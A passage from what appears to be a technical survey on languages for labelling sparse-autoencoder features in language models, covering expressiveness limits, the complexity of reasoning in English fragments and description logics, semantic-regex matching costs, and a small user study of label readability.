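An explainer usually sees the passages in which a feature fires most strongly. A suppressor lowers the activation, so passages that contain it are left out. The explainer therefore sees web addresses that don't mention Twitter and will probably write "the end of a web address". Nothing in these passages points to the exception "except Twitter's", because they also lack thousands of other words. To find the exception, the explainer needs a contrasting case, such as a Twitter address on which the feature doesn't fire. Random inactive passages rarely supply one, since few of them contain a web address.

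Counts are hard to notice for a similar reason. If every passage mentions "games" several times, the description "the word games" fits all of them, and the explainer needs passages with only one or two mentions to discover that these are not enough to activate the feature. Short excerpts make this harder because an excerpt of 32 tokens, a common length in labelling work, may cut off the earlier mentions.

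So prose labels tend to leave out exceptions, even though English can express them with "unless". Friedman and colleagues found the exceptions by looking at the weights, where a suppressor has a score like any other feature. An explainer given those scores could have described the exceptions in English.

### Gaps, absences and counts in each language

Only some of the languages can state such a rule once someone has found it. In the formulas below, "follows" means "comes anywhere after".

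| Rule | Prose | Semantic regex | Description logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | "then" after an earlier "if" | no operator for gaps | Then ⊓ ∃follows.If |
| Absence | "com" after "://" with no earlier "twitter" | no negation | Com ⊓ ∃follows.Slashes ⊓ ¬∃follows.Twitter |
| Minimum count | any word after at least three mentions of "games" | no way to count across gaps | ≥3 follows.Games |
| Comparison | more opening than closing brackets so far | no way to compare counts | not in the standard logics |

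Someone could still write [:field "com" in an address that isn't Twitter's:], but that is an English label in brackets. Operators for gaps and negation would be a better solution and would add only a few lines to the grammar. (The PENS classes for expressiveness are too coarse to show such differences.)

Comparisons are harder to add. Ordinary regular expressions can express gaps, absences and any fixed count, but they cannot compare two counts that have no upper limit. Because a model's input is limited in length, a regular expression could in principle list every allowed combination of counts, but it would be unreadable.

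### A hundred rules in fifteen tokens

A list of 100 skip-gram rules is exact but a poor label. Some lists have an obvious summary. For example, the highest-scoring rules for one first-layer feature pair "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck" with later words such as "sober", "cruise" and "seat". "Driving terms after a mention of a vehicle" covers these well enough, although it omits the exact pairs.

A short summary is possible only if the rules have something in common. The SAE that supplied the input features has 24,576 of them, which makes about 604 million ordered pairs. Picking out an arbitrary set of 100 pairs takes

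log₂ C(604,000,000, 100) ≈ 2,390 bits

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A label of 15 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 234 bits. No language, formal or natural, could therefore give every such list its own 15-token label. Real features are more regular than arbitrary lists, and a single rule explains most of the "if" and "then" feature. But the worse fit in later layers suggests that many features there have no short and accurate description in terms of token patterns.

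### Concepts without a word

Researchers can shorten a long description by inventing a word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that interpretability needs new words because models have concepts that no human word names. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Even a neuron that tracks sentiment will differ from the human concept of sentiment, and researchers who label it "sentiment" are likely to overlook the differences. A new word, or an existing word with a marker, such as "sentiment_M", reminds them that the concept is the machine's.

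Their best example of an unnamed concept comes from chess. Other researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The concepts were new to the grandmasters, who were able to learn them.

Hewitt and colleagues largely accept the objection that existing words can be combined to describe anything. They grant that a description may exist for any concept, though a long and cumbersome one, and ask readers to imagine having to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. On this view, a word missing from English only makes labels longer. But a label limited to a closed vocabulary can't work around a missing word, which was the problem with the neuron for vertical rails.

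Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested coined words on Gemma 3 4B. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and froze everything except the numbers that represent this token. They then trained those numbers on prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer", paired with answers of the desired kind. Afterwards they asked the model what the new word meant and used its reply in place of the word. The scores show how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training answers each version closed:

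| Concept | New word | Model's description of it | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A longer description in ordinary English recovered most of the new word's effect, while a single English word usually didn't. This fits the view that a missing word mainly makes descriptions longer. However, the researchers chose all seven concepts, so the experiment doesn't show that models have concepts people can't name. The position paper came closer to testing this by training a word for whatever Gemma rated as a good answer. Gemma rated answers that were "extremely" good in this sense 3.8 out of 5 on average, and "extremely not" good ones 3.2. The difference is modest, and Gemma often gave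 its lowest ratings to refusals, which English already has a word for.

Any label language built from English words may include words that models use differently from people. When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack". Requests for "a lack answer" then cut its average answer length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also cut the median answer length of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate model, from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief". Since language models also grade labels, a label could score well because the explainer and evaluator both use a word in a sense that people don't know. Restricting the vocabulary wouldn't prevent this unless people checked how the models use each word.

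A coined word also means nothing to a reader without a definition or examples. A feature's number in the dictionary is already a name of this kind. The advantage of a word is that people can use it in other labels, and a formal language suits this well because its users can define a term once and then build on it.

### Concepts as sets of inputs

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure the mismatch between human and machine concepts. It treats a human concept as the set of inputs that fit it, and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. A label is accurate to the extent that the two sets agree. A feature that looks polysemantic may then be a coherent set for which people have no word. The paper mentions an image neuron that fires on cats and cars, which another researcher interprets as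 detecting a shape the two share.

Their account also shows which concepts a single feature can pick out. A standard SAE feature fires when wᵢ · x + cᵢ > 0, so its boundary is a flat cut through the space of activations. Let X be the set of all inputs and C the concept. The convex hull of a set, Conv, is the smallest region that contains the set and everything between its members. One feature can separate C from the other inputs if and only if

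Conv(C) ∩ cl(Conv(X \ C)) = ∅

Here X \ C means the inputs outside C, and cl adds the edge of the region. The condition is that the two hulls do not overlap.

Suppose a model stores ages along a line from 1 to 100. A single feature can represent "18 or older", because the range from 18 to 100 doesn't overlap with the range from 1 to 17. It can't represent "teenager", because the other ages span the range from 1 to 100, which includes the teens. Two features joined by "and" can represent "teenager" if one fires above 12 and the other fires below 20. But no number of features joined by "and" can represent "teenager or pensioner", since any region they define that includes both groups also includes the 40-year-olds between them.

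Representing a concept with a one-word name can therefore require several features, and one feature can cover a region that has no name. The result applies to what standard SAEs could represent with suitable weights, which training may not find.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the two kinds of set in 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using 168,964 single tokens. For each letter of the alphabet, they took the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The feature roughly matched the letter in only 5% of cases. Most commonly, the feature's set included almost all the right tokens but was 2.7 times too large. Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place, so they describe the concept as roughly "the letter near the start". Even that description is inexact, because the feature for "b" also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". The descriptions they tried,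 including rules written by a language model, typically reached an F1 score of only 0.55 to 0.65 on the whole vocabulary.

Zhang and colleagues also started from the features and looked for a letter, prefix or form (a leading space or a capital) that matched each one. Of about 270,000 features, 89% matched none. Those properties concern only spelling, though, and many features presumably track meaning. A more informative result comes from a language model that was free to write any rule. It produced one for 79% of a random sample of features, but only 26% of the sample had a rule that passed a test on new tokens. So ordinary language, at least as this model used it, failed for about three quarters of the features. Good descriptions of those features may still exist, because the model saw tokens without their context and, as the researchers note, tended to generalise too far from the most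 striking ones.

They also tested the main attraction of a formal language, which is that labels can be combined. They took 120 pairs of features that often fire together and looked at the tokens on which both fire. A rule written specially for this overlap had an F1 score above 0.7 for 31% of pairs, but joining the two features' own rules with "and" did so for only 7.5%. An "and" with an exact meaning doesn't help much when the labels it joins are approximate, probably because their errors accumulate. If each rule covers 70% of its feature's tokens and the misses are independent, the combined rule covers only 49% of the overlap.

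### Strength of activation

Treating a feature as a set of inputs also discards how strongly the feature fires on each one. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Semantic regexes and description logic make the same assumption, since an input either fits the label or doesn't.

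A formal language could describe how strongly a feature activates by giving a label for each of several thresholds. For a feature that responds to food, one label might cover all inputs that activate it above 8 (pizza) and another all inputs that activate it above 3 (pizza or pasta). Each label is exact, but every added threshold makes the description longer. Fuzzy logics, which treat membership as a matter of degree, are an alternative, but none of the label languages discussed so far has adopted them.

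An English description can state what a feature responds to, how strongly it responds, and which words it makes more likely. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, quotes a machine-written label for a feature that fires on "grow". According to this label, the feature is most active when the word refers literally to an increase in size, and less active on "rise" and "expand". The label also lists words that the feature makes more likely, such as "louder" and "rapidly". It is more than 100 words long, while the human label for the same feature is just "grow" and "grown".

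Short machine-written labels leave out as much as the human-written one. Grindrod also prints a random sample of 25 labels for features in Gemma 2 2B, such as "references to salt in various contexts". None describes how the feature's activation strength varies or how the feature affects the model's output.

Stating a feature's strength doesn't explain what that strength means. Grindrod asks what it would mean to halve the "royal" component of "king", given that a person is usually either royal or not. The strength might reflect how confident the model is, how typical the example is, or how much the topic matters in the passage. Researchers have to find out which before they can include it in a label, whatever language they use.

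### Triggers and effects

An SAE feature has two sets of weights. In the formulas given earlier, wᵢ determines when the feature fires and dᵢ is the direction it adds to the reconstructed activations. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the first part of an SAE as detecting and the second as generating. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts features by whether they mainly respond to the input or mainly affect the output. If a label is based only on passages that activate the feature, it describes what makes the feature fire, and readers have to guess its effect.

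*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the guess would be wrong. One feature fires on text about competition in business and finance, and it makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", so neither "business competition" nor "war" would be an adequate label alone.

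One study compared labels based on the passages that activate a feature with labels based on the feature's effects on the model's output. One way to find these effects is to multiply the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, which shows the tokens the feature promotes. Another is to amplify the feature and record which tokens become more likely. To test whether a label described the effects, the study generated texts while amplifying the feature and, separately, each of two random features. A language model then had to pick the set of texts that fitted the label, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time. For SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, labels based on passages succeeded 49% of the time, and labels from the two effect-based methods succeeded 57% and 55% of the time.

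Labels based on passages described triggers better. But giving the explainer both kinds of evidence raised the success rate on triggers too, from about 57% to 67%. All these labels were in English, so the improvement came entirely from the evidence.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared trigger and effect labels by hand for 100 features, using labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the effect label was a more general version of the trigger label. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for the remaining 13% they had no clear connection. A label with room for only one description would therefore be clearly incomplete for at least a third of these features.

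Features with the same grammatical trigger can have different effects on a model's output. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied how Pythia-70M, a very small model, chooses between "is" and "are". Removing certain "plural" features from a plural subject made the model produce a singular verb. Other features also mark plural nouns but have no influence on the verb, and "plural noun" would be a correct trigger label for both kinds. Features for the singular had less effect than those for the plural, so the model apparently represents the singular mostly by the absence of a plural feature. An auditor who searched the labels for "singular" would miss this, however well each label was written. The results were similar in two larger models.

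Researchers can also know a feature's effects without knowing what triggers it. Some features are "dead": they never fire on the sample of text used for labelling, so an explainer has no passages to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features from Gemma 2 2B and wrote prompts based on the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. Of the dead features in the main stream, 62% fired on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% of those in the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

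All of the restricted languages could describe effects with little change. The rules of Friedman and colleagues already use an arrow for effects, as in "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". A semantic regex could have one pattern for the trigger and another for the effect, in line with what Boggust and colleagues suggest for future languages. In description logic, a label could describe the feature itself, as in ∃firesOn.BusinessCompetition ⊓ ∃promotes.War.

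A fixed format might even have an advantage over prose here. If every label needed a slot for the effect, an empty slot would show that nobody had tested it, whereas a prose label like "business competition" looks complete. But English labels could follow the same template, and filling the slot would still require experiments on the model. Some effects would also remain hard to put in words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that their methods, which describe effects through the model's own tokens, may not work for features that track something like a token's position.

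## Decidability: what a machine can work out from labels

A restricted language can express less than English, but a program may be able to reason with what is written in it. A question is decidable if some procedure always ends with the right yes or no. In the simplest label languages, the main questions about labels are decidable and quick to answer. Negation and counting can make them far slower to answer, and in full first-order logic no procedure answers them all. But labels are short, and the simple languages can express many of them. The lack of stated relations between the labels' concepts is a bigger obstacle, because a program can infer very little without them.

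### Four questions

Let ⟦L⟧ be the extension of a label L, as before.

| Question | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | w ∈ ⟦L⟧ | Does "Diaz" in "Senator Diaz" fit "last name after a political title"? |
| Equivalence | ⟦L₁⟧ = ⟦L₂⟧ | Do "last name" and "surname" cover the same words? |
| Subsumption | ⟦L₁⟧ ⊆ ⟦L₂⟧ | Is every last name after a political title also a last name after a title? |
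| Consistency | a set of statements can all be true | Can two labels and a known fact about their features all hold? |

Equivalence and subsumption concern every possible text, unlike membership, which concerns only one. A single counterexample can refute a subsumption, but no finite sample of passages can confirm it, so a program has to work from what the labels mean. Logicians define subsumption relative to a knowledge base K, as in concept induction. *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics* (2020) defines the subsumption problem as deciding whether C ⊑ D ("every C is a D") holds in every interpretation that makes K true.

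The questions are closely connected. Two labels are equivalent if each subsumes the other. And if the language has negation, subsumption reduces to consistency:

C ⊑ D if and only if nothing can belong to C ⊓ ¬D

This is why much of the research studies consistency alone. Here is an example with labels:

1. Every last name that follows a political title activates feature 7.
2. Every last name activates feature 9.
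3. Nothing activates both feature 7 and feature 9.
4. Some last name follows a political title.

These statements can't all be true, because the name in the fourth would activate both features. Any three of them are consistent. If an auditor knows the third and fourth from recorded activations, a program can conclude that at least one of the two labels is wrong.

### One subsumption, with and without its axiom

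Take the label for "Senator Diaz" and a more general one:

L₁ = LastName ⊓ ∃follows.PoliticalTitle

L₂ = LastName ⊓ ∃follows.Title

Suppose the knowledge base contains one statement, or axiom: PoliticalTitle ⊑ Title. Then L₁ ⊑ L₂ follows in four steps:

1. Let x be anything that fits L₁. Then x is a last name, and x follows some y that is a political title.
2. By the axiom, y is a title.
3. So x follows a title, which means that x belongs to ∃follows.Title.
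4. Since x is also a last name, x fits L₂.

Without the axiom, the inference fails. To show this, it is enough to find one interpretation in which something fits L₁ but not L₂:

LastName = {Diaz}, PoliticalTitle = {Senator}, Title = ∅, follows = {(Diaz, Senator)}

Diaz fits L₁ here, but not L₂, because nothing is a title. This looks absurd only to someone who reads the names as English. To the program they are unrelated symbols, like LastName and Surname earlier. (Even with the axiom, the labels aren't equivalent, since "Jones" in "Doctor Jones" fits only L₂.)

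A semantic regex supports the same inference. If everything that matches S also matches S′, then everything that matches the sequence S T also matches S′ T. For example, if [:field title:] covers everything in [:field political title:], then [:field title:][:field last name:] covers everything that [:field political title:][:field last name:] does. This conclusion follows from the premise by the rules of the grammar, but someone still has to supply the premise that [:field title:] covers [:field political title:].

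Medicine uses this kind of reasoning on a large scale. SNOMED CT is a dictionary of clinical terms written in description logic. As *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (2025) explains, it defines a disorder of the endocrine system as

Disease ⊓ ∃FindingSite.StructureOfEndocrineSystem

This has the same form as the label for "Senator Diaz". SNOMED CT also contains the background statements that labels lack, such as "diabetes mellitus is a disease".

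A derivation like this is about labels, and it holds for the features only if the labels are accurate. Suppose feature 1 is labeled L₁ and fires on exactly what its label covers, while feature 2 is labeled L₂ and fires on 80% of what its label covers. The missing 20% could include every last name after a political title. The two features would then never fire together, even though L₁ falls under L₂.

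### How hard fragments of English are

Logicians have measured how quickly checking consistency becomes harder as a language's grammar grows. They often work with fragments of English, which are sets of sentences built from a few templates. According to Kuhn, the main difference between a fragment and a controlled language is that researchers pick out a fragment to study it and design a controlled language to use it.

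The results are complexity classes, which describe how the time or memory a problem needs grows with its size in the worst case. NLogSpace problems are the easiest here, and all of them have polynomial-time solutions, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For NP-complete problems, a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. ExpTime-complete problems provably have no such method, and NExpTime-complete ones are at least as hard. Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, classify five fragments, each of which adds something to an earlier one:

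| Fragment | Example | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogistic, with negated nouns | Some non-artist is not a beekeeper | NLogSpace-complete |
| Relative clauses | Every artist who is not a musician is a writer | NP-complete |
| Transitive verbs | Every carpenter admires some writer | ExpTime-complete |
| Transitive verbs inside relative clauses | Every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician | ExpTime-complete |
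| Bound pronouns | Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him | NExpTime-complete |
| Full first-order logic | no restriction to templates | undecidable |

The last row matters for controlled English because Attempto translates its sentences into first-order logic. So an exact meaning doesn't guarantee decidability. A good theorem prover will eventually find a proof if one sentence follows from others, but it may run forever if the sentence doesn't follow.

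The syllogistic is easy to check because each sentence links only two nouns. Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, describe how to check such sentences for contradictions on a graph. Each noun and each negated noun is a point. "Every artist is a beekeeper" adds an arrow from "artist" to "beekeeper" and another from "non-beekeeper" to "non-artist". If the arrows lead from "artist" to "non-carpenter", then "Some artist is a carpenter" contradicts the other sentences. A program only has to look for a few kinds of path that indicate a contradiction.

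It would be natural to blame the transitive verbs for the jump to ExpTime, but verbs alone don't cause it. Pratt-Hartmann and Moss (2008), in *Logics for the Relational Syllogistic*, tested verbs and negated nouns separately:

| | No transitive verbs | Transitive verbs |
|---|---|---|
| No negated nouns | NLogSpace-complete | NLogSpace-complete |
| Negated nouns | NLogSpace-complete | ExpTime-complete |

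Each addition is harmless alone, and only the combination is expensive. Their proof shows why. With both, someone can express a rule about three nouns, such as "Every artist who is a beekeeper is a carpenter", without using a relative clause. It takes three sentences, in which "admires" and "dentist" are words that occur nowhere else:

1. Every non-carpenter admires some dentist.
2. No artist admires any non-artist.
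3. No beekeeper admires any artist.

Suppose somebody is an artist and a beekeeper but not a carpenter. By the first sentence, this person admires some dentist. If the dentist isn't an artist, the second sentence is false, and if the dentist is an artist, the third is false. So the three sentences exclude such a person, just as the rule does. They put no other restriction on artists, beekeepers and carpenters, since "admires" can always be interpreted in a way that makes all three sentences true.

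Rules of this kind, together with negation, let the sentences describe arbitrary combinations of properties. With n nouns there are 2ⁿ combinations, about a billion for 30 nouns. Verbs connect these combinations, because "every p admires some q" means that each p must have a q to admire, who may in turn have to admire someone else. In the worst case, a program has to work through a large part of this network of combinations.

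Madusanka and colleagues define their transitive-verb fragment with relative clauses in one place and without them in another. It is ExpTime-complete under both definitions, because the proof doesn't need relative clauses. *Exploring the Landscape of Relational Syllogistic Logics* (2018) reports that adding negated nouns causes a similar jump in a related family of languages, from co-NP-complete (the counterpart of NP-complete for questions about whether a conclusion follows) to ExpTime-complete.

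Negation has a similar effect on relative clauses. According to Schlegel and colleagues, checking consistency takes only polynomial time if the clauses are positive, as in "every artist who is a dentist is a carpenter". It becomes NP-complete once "who is not" is allowed, because the negation introduces an "or". "Every artist who is not a dentist is a carpenter" means that every artist is a dentist or a carpenter. Each "or" gives the program two cases to consider, so twenty independent ones give about a million combinations.

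Counting also makes consistency harder to check. In *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments*, Pratt-Hartmann adds phrases such as "at least 3" and "at most 7". Checking consistency becomes NP-complete for the plain syllogistic and NExpTime-complete with transitive verbs. So labels might be much harder to check in a language that could say "after at least three mentions of 'games'".

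These are worst cases, and ordinary cases can be much easier. Schlegel and colleagues generated random sets of 15 to 30 sentences, and when a set was contradictory, proving the contradiction took only 3.5 of its sentences on average. For sets of 30 to 45 sentences, the average was about 3.6. Their theorem prover finished on every problem, including those in the ExpTime-complete fragment. However, labels aren't random sentences, and a knowledge base for a large dictionary would have far more than 45 statements.

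### Description logics and the trade-off

Complexity belongs to a whole language, not to a single sentence. "Every last-name that follows a political-title activates the feature" has a transitive verb inside a relative clause, so it belongs to a fragment of English that is ExpTime-complete. But someone can also write it in EL, a small description logic in which reasoning takes polynomial time:

LastName ⊓ ∃follows.PoliticalTitle ⊑ ActivatesFeature

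EL is fast because of what it leaves out. It allows "and" (⊓) and "some" (∃), but not negation, "or" or "only". The table shows how the cost rises with the labels from earlier sections:

| Logic | What it adds | Label that needs it | Subsumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL | "and", "some" | LastName ⊓ ∃follows.PoliticalTitle | polynomial time |
| ALC without axioms | "not", "or", "only" | Com ⊓ ∃follows.Slashes ⊓ ¬∃follows.Twitter | PSpace-complete |
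| ALC with unrestricted axioms | any background statement in ALC | the same label, with facts about its concepts | ExpTime-complete |
| SROIQ | counting and many properties of relations | ≥3 follows.Games | N2ExpTime-hard |

The results for EL and ALC come from *Generalized Satisfiability for the Description Logic ALC* (2011), and the one for SROIQ from *An Experiment on the Connection between the DLs' Family DL&lt;ForAllPiZero&gt;* (2012). PSpace-complete problems need only a polynomial amount of memory, but nobody knows how to solve them in polynomial time. N2ExpTime allows running time to grow doubly exponentially, as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about four billion when n is 5. Smaller logics than SROIQ can also count, so the complexity in the last row comes from SROIQ's full set of features, not from counting alone.

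A program for EL derives consequences by a few fixed rules until it finds nothing new. It first gives a name to every part of every label. Each consequence then says either that A ⊑ B or that A ⊑ ∃r.B, so with n names and m relations there are at most

n² + mn²

consequences. The "Senator Diaz" example has seven names (three concepts, two labels, and the two parts that begin with ∃) and one relation, which gives at most 98. The program can't run forever, and it never has to split the problem into cases.

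Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman made this trade-off famous in their 1980s paper *Expressiveness and Tractability in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*. According to *Knowledge Representation in Bicategories of Relations* (2017), the earliest papers on description logic already emphasised it. The trade-off is uneven, as the results for negated nouns show. A designer can sometimes add grammar without making reasoning harder, but at other times a small addition makes it much harder.

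EL's simplicity has a drawback for auditors: every knowledge base in EL is consistent, so a program can never detect a conflict between labels. A small extension called EL⊥ fixes this by adding a symbol, ⊥, for the class with no members. It can state that nothing activates both feature 7 and feature 9:

Activates7 ⊓ Activates9 ⊑ ⊥

Reasoning in EL⊥ still takes only polynomial time, according to *Combining Proofs for Description Logic and Concrete Domain Reasoning (Technical Report)* (2023). Given a recorded example of a last name after a political title, a program could therefore find the conflict in the four statements above without the extra computing time that ALC can require.

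SROIQ also doesn't let users count with a relation they have declared transitive, because that combination can make reasoning undecidable. If "follows" means "comes anywhere after", it is transitive, since x follows z whenever x follows y and y follows z. Someone who wants the label ≥3 follows.Games therefore has to leave out the declaration that "follows" is transitive, and the program will miss inferences that depend on it.

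Experience with SNOMED CT suggests that dictionaries as large as an SAE's are manageable in a simple logic. *The Logical Difference for the Lightweight Description Logic EL* (2014) reports that the January 2009 version had 310,013 concept names and 62 relations. But polynomial-time algorithms can still be slow or run out of memory. That paper compares versions of the dictionary, and in one set of tests the program ran out of memory on 8 of 41 subsets when it had to compute every possible membership consequence.

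For richer logics, theory predicts little about how long reasoning over a particular knowledge base will take, so researchers time their programs on real ones. *Extending Consequence-Based Reasoning to SRIQ* (2016) calls a knowledge base "easy" for a program if the program sorts all the concepts in it into a hierarchy within ten seconds, and "hard" if the program fails or runs out of time. Nobody seems to have run such a test on feature labels, which would be more uniform than most knowledge bases.

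### When matching calls a language model

The four questions divide differently for semantic regexes. A program can often answer the membership question, but only by querying a language model about each field. *Membership Testing for Semantic Regular Expressions* analyses a similar language, which extends ordinary regular expressions with true-or-false questions about a piece of text. An oracle, such as a language model or a database, answers these questions.

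The matching program works in two passes. It first looks for the parts of the pattern that need no oracle, such as exact strings, and records which pieces of text would still have to pass which questions. Then it asks the oracle and combines the answers. For a pattern of length |r| and a text of length |w|, the number of questions is at most proportional to

|r| |w|²

The square appears because a field can match any continuous stretch of text, and a text of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 such stretches. A passage of 32 tokens has 528 stretches. The pattern [:field political title:][:field last name:] has two fields, so it could require 1,056 questions for one passage. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens for labelling, which is enough for 312,500 such passages and up to 330 million questions for a single label.

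Few patterns would come near this limit. In [:field time:][:symbol p.m.:], only the stretches that end just before "p.m." matter, so a passage with one "p.m." needs at most 31 questions. Limiting each field to a single word would also reduce the number of questions, as would storing answers for words that recur. But for some patterns, any correct method needs a number of questions proportional to |w|². In tests with nine patterns, the two-pass program needed 51% fewer questions than a simpler one and processed text 101 times as fast. It spent about half its running time on the oracle.

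A context adds a second layer of questions, because the oracle receives only the stretch of text it is asked about and can't determine from that whether "blue" has a political sense. A pattern can include a question about whether the whole passage is about politics, which puts one question inside another. The paper's example of such nesting is a search for celebrities, such as Paris Hilton, whose names contain the name of a city. Nesting doesn't raise the limit on the number of questions, but it may make the program's own running time grow with the cube of the text's length instead of the square.

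The analysis also assumes that the oracle always answers the same question the same way, which language models don't always do. The researchers set the model's temperature to zero and stored its earlier answers. This makes the results repeatable but not necessarily correct. A new version of the model could also change what every label covers.

Equivalence and subsumption are harder still. Suppose a program has to determine whether [:field title:] covers everything in [:field political title:], and can only query the oracle about particular strings. A single string in the second field but not the first would show that it doesn't. If there is no such string, the program can never stop, because there is always another string to try. Limiting the length makes the search finite but still impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion strings of three tokens.

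Exact patterns don't have this problem, because equivalence is decidable for ordinary regular expressions. A program can therefore compare the patterns Lu and colleagues wrote for families of features. A program can also prove some facts about semantic regexes from the grammar alone. For example, [:symbol fruit:]|[:symbol Fruit:] and [:symbol Fruit:]|[:symbol fruit:] match the same strings, although a string comparison would treat them as different.

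### Letting a language model judge English labels

A much simpler way to compare [:field title:] with [:field political title:] is to ask a language model whether every political title is a title. If that works, the model could presumably compare whole labels in ordinary English too, and nobody would need a decidable language.

The published tests of this ability are discouraging but old. Madusanka and colleagues trained two models to decide whether sets of English sentences were consistent. They chose a kind of set that is about equally likely to be consistent or inconsistent, because those tend to be the hardest. T5-large, a model from 2019, reached 88.3% on the syllogistic fragment and only 70.1% on the fragment with pronouns. Guessing would score 50%. When the problems had more nouns and verbs than those in training, accuracy on the two fragments fell to about 71% and 58%. Of the models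 tested without special training, only GPT-4 did reasonably better than chance.

Schlegel and colleagues found that earlier models had learned patterns in their training data more than rules of logic. On the fragment with negated nouns and transitive verbs, models trained on random examples recognised 98% of contradictions with short proofs and 70% of those with long ones.

These results are probably weak evidence about current models, which reason far better than GPT-4 did. The test problems also averaged 14 to 19 sentences, whereas comparing two labels usually takes a single short step. The hard part is often vocabulary, such as whether a judge holds a political title, and a theorem prover can't help with that. Asking a good language model is probably the best available way to compare a few pairs of labels, and it needs no new notation.

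One reason for caution is that a comparison of vague labels may have no definite answer, so a model's yes or no depends on an unstated reading of them. Models may also have learned a looser standard of inference. Schlegel and colleagues point out that standard datasets often label "Alice is holding a dog" and "Alice is holding a cat" as contradictory, although someone could hold both. A model trained on such examples might reject "dogs" and "cats" as labels for the same feature, although a polysemantic feature could easily respond to both.

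Scale is a larger problem. A dictionary of 65,000 features has about four billion ordered pairs of labels. As an invented example, suppose that one pair in 10,000 is a true subsumption and that the model classifies 99% of pairs of each kind correctly. It would find 396,000 of the 400,000 true subsumptions but also report about 40 million false ones, so only about 1% of its positive answers would be right. This estimate is too pessimistic, since a good model would almost never misclassify a pair like "commas" and "pizza", and a search for similar labels could remove most pairs beforehand. But the remaining pairs would be the difficult ones. The answers might also be inconsistent. For example, a model can answer that A falls under B and B under C, but that A does not fall under C.

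A logic program doesn't make this last mistake, but its conclusions can be wrong if its axioms are. If someone adds Title ⊑ PoliticalTitle by accident, the error affects every label about titles. An inconsistent knowledge base in ALC is worse, because every statement follows from a contradiction, so the program will confirm any subsumption. But the program can list the axioms behind each conclusion, so a person can find the faulty one and delete it.

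The two methods can also be combined. A language model could propose axioms about single concepts, people could check the doubtful ones, and a logic program could work out the consequences for whole labels. This works best with a closed vocabulary. A list of 1,000 concepts has 999,000 ordered pairs, about one four-thousandth of the number of ordered pairs of labels in the dictionary of 65,000 features. With an open vocabulary, the number of questions for the language model keeps growing.

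## Learnability: can people and models use a restricted language

For a program's reasoning about labels to be useful, the labels must be written correctly and people must be able to read the conclusions. Language models write most feature labels and people do most of the reading, so writing and reading need separate tests. AI experts seem to read semantic regexes well when given a short key, although the evidence is one small study. Models can write in a language they have never seen if the prompt contains enough examples, but some reason worse when they have to follow a strict format.

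### A reading test with 24 AI experts

Huang and colleagues expected readers of a restricted English to need training. In their user study, Boggust and colleagues gave 24 participants, all AI experts from one organisation, only a short description of semantic regexes and one worked example. The labels described 12 features of GPT-2 Small, and each participant read three semantic regexes and three prose labels, all for different features. The prose labels came from max-acts, which was more accurate but wordier than the other prose method in the benchmark.

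For each label, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss, a phrase that almost fits the label but shouldn't activate it. If a(p) is the feature's activation on a phrase p, and q is the near miss, the reader's score is

max(a(p₁), a(p₂), a(p₃)) − a(q)

A high score suggests that the reader knows what the feature does and does not fire on. On average, readers of the semantic regex did as well or better on 9 of the 12 features.

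One of these features fires on forms of the phrase "expected to". Its prose label included a remark that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction, and one reader took this as a condition for the feature to fire. So the reader wrote a near miss about someone who doesn't know the meaning of the phrase "expected to". The sentence expresses no anticipation or prediction, but the feature fired strongly on it. The semantic regex, [:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:], contains no remark that a reader could mistake for a condition.

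Another feature fires on times followed by "p.m.". Everyone who read [:field time:][:symbol p.m.:] included "p.m." in their phrases. The prose label mentioned hours "in the 'p.m.' format", and one reader took it to mean any time in the evening and left "p.m." out.

Prose labels did much better on two features. One fires on days of the week within full sentences. Many people given the label [:field days of the week:] wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The prose label, "days of the week indicating specific events", led people to write longer phrases with higher activations. The prose label doesn't mention full sentences either, so it seems to have worked better only because its wording happened to suggest longer phrases.

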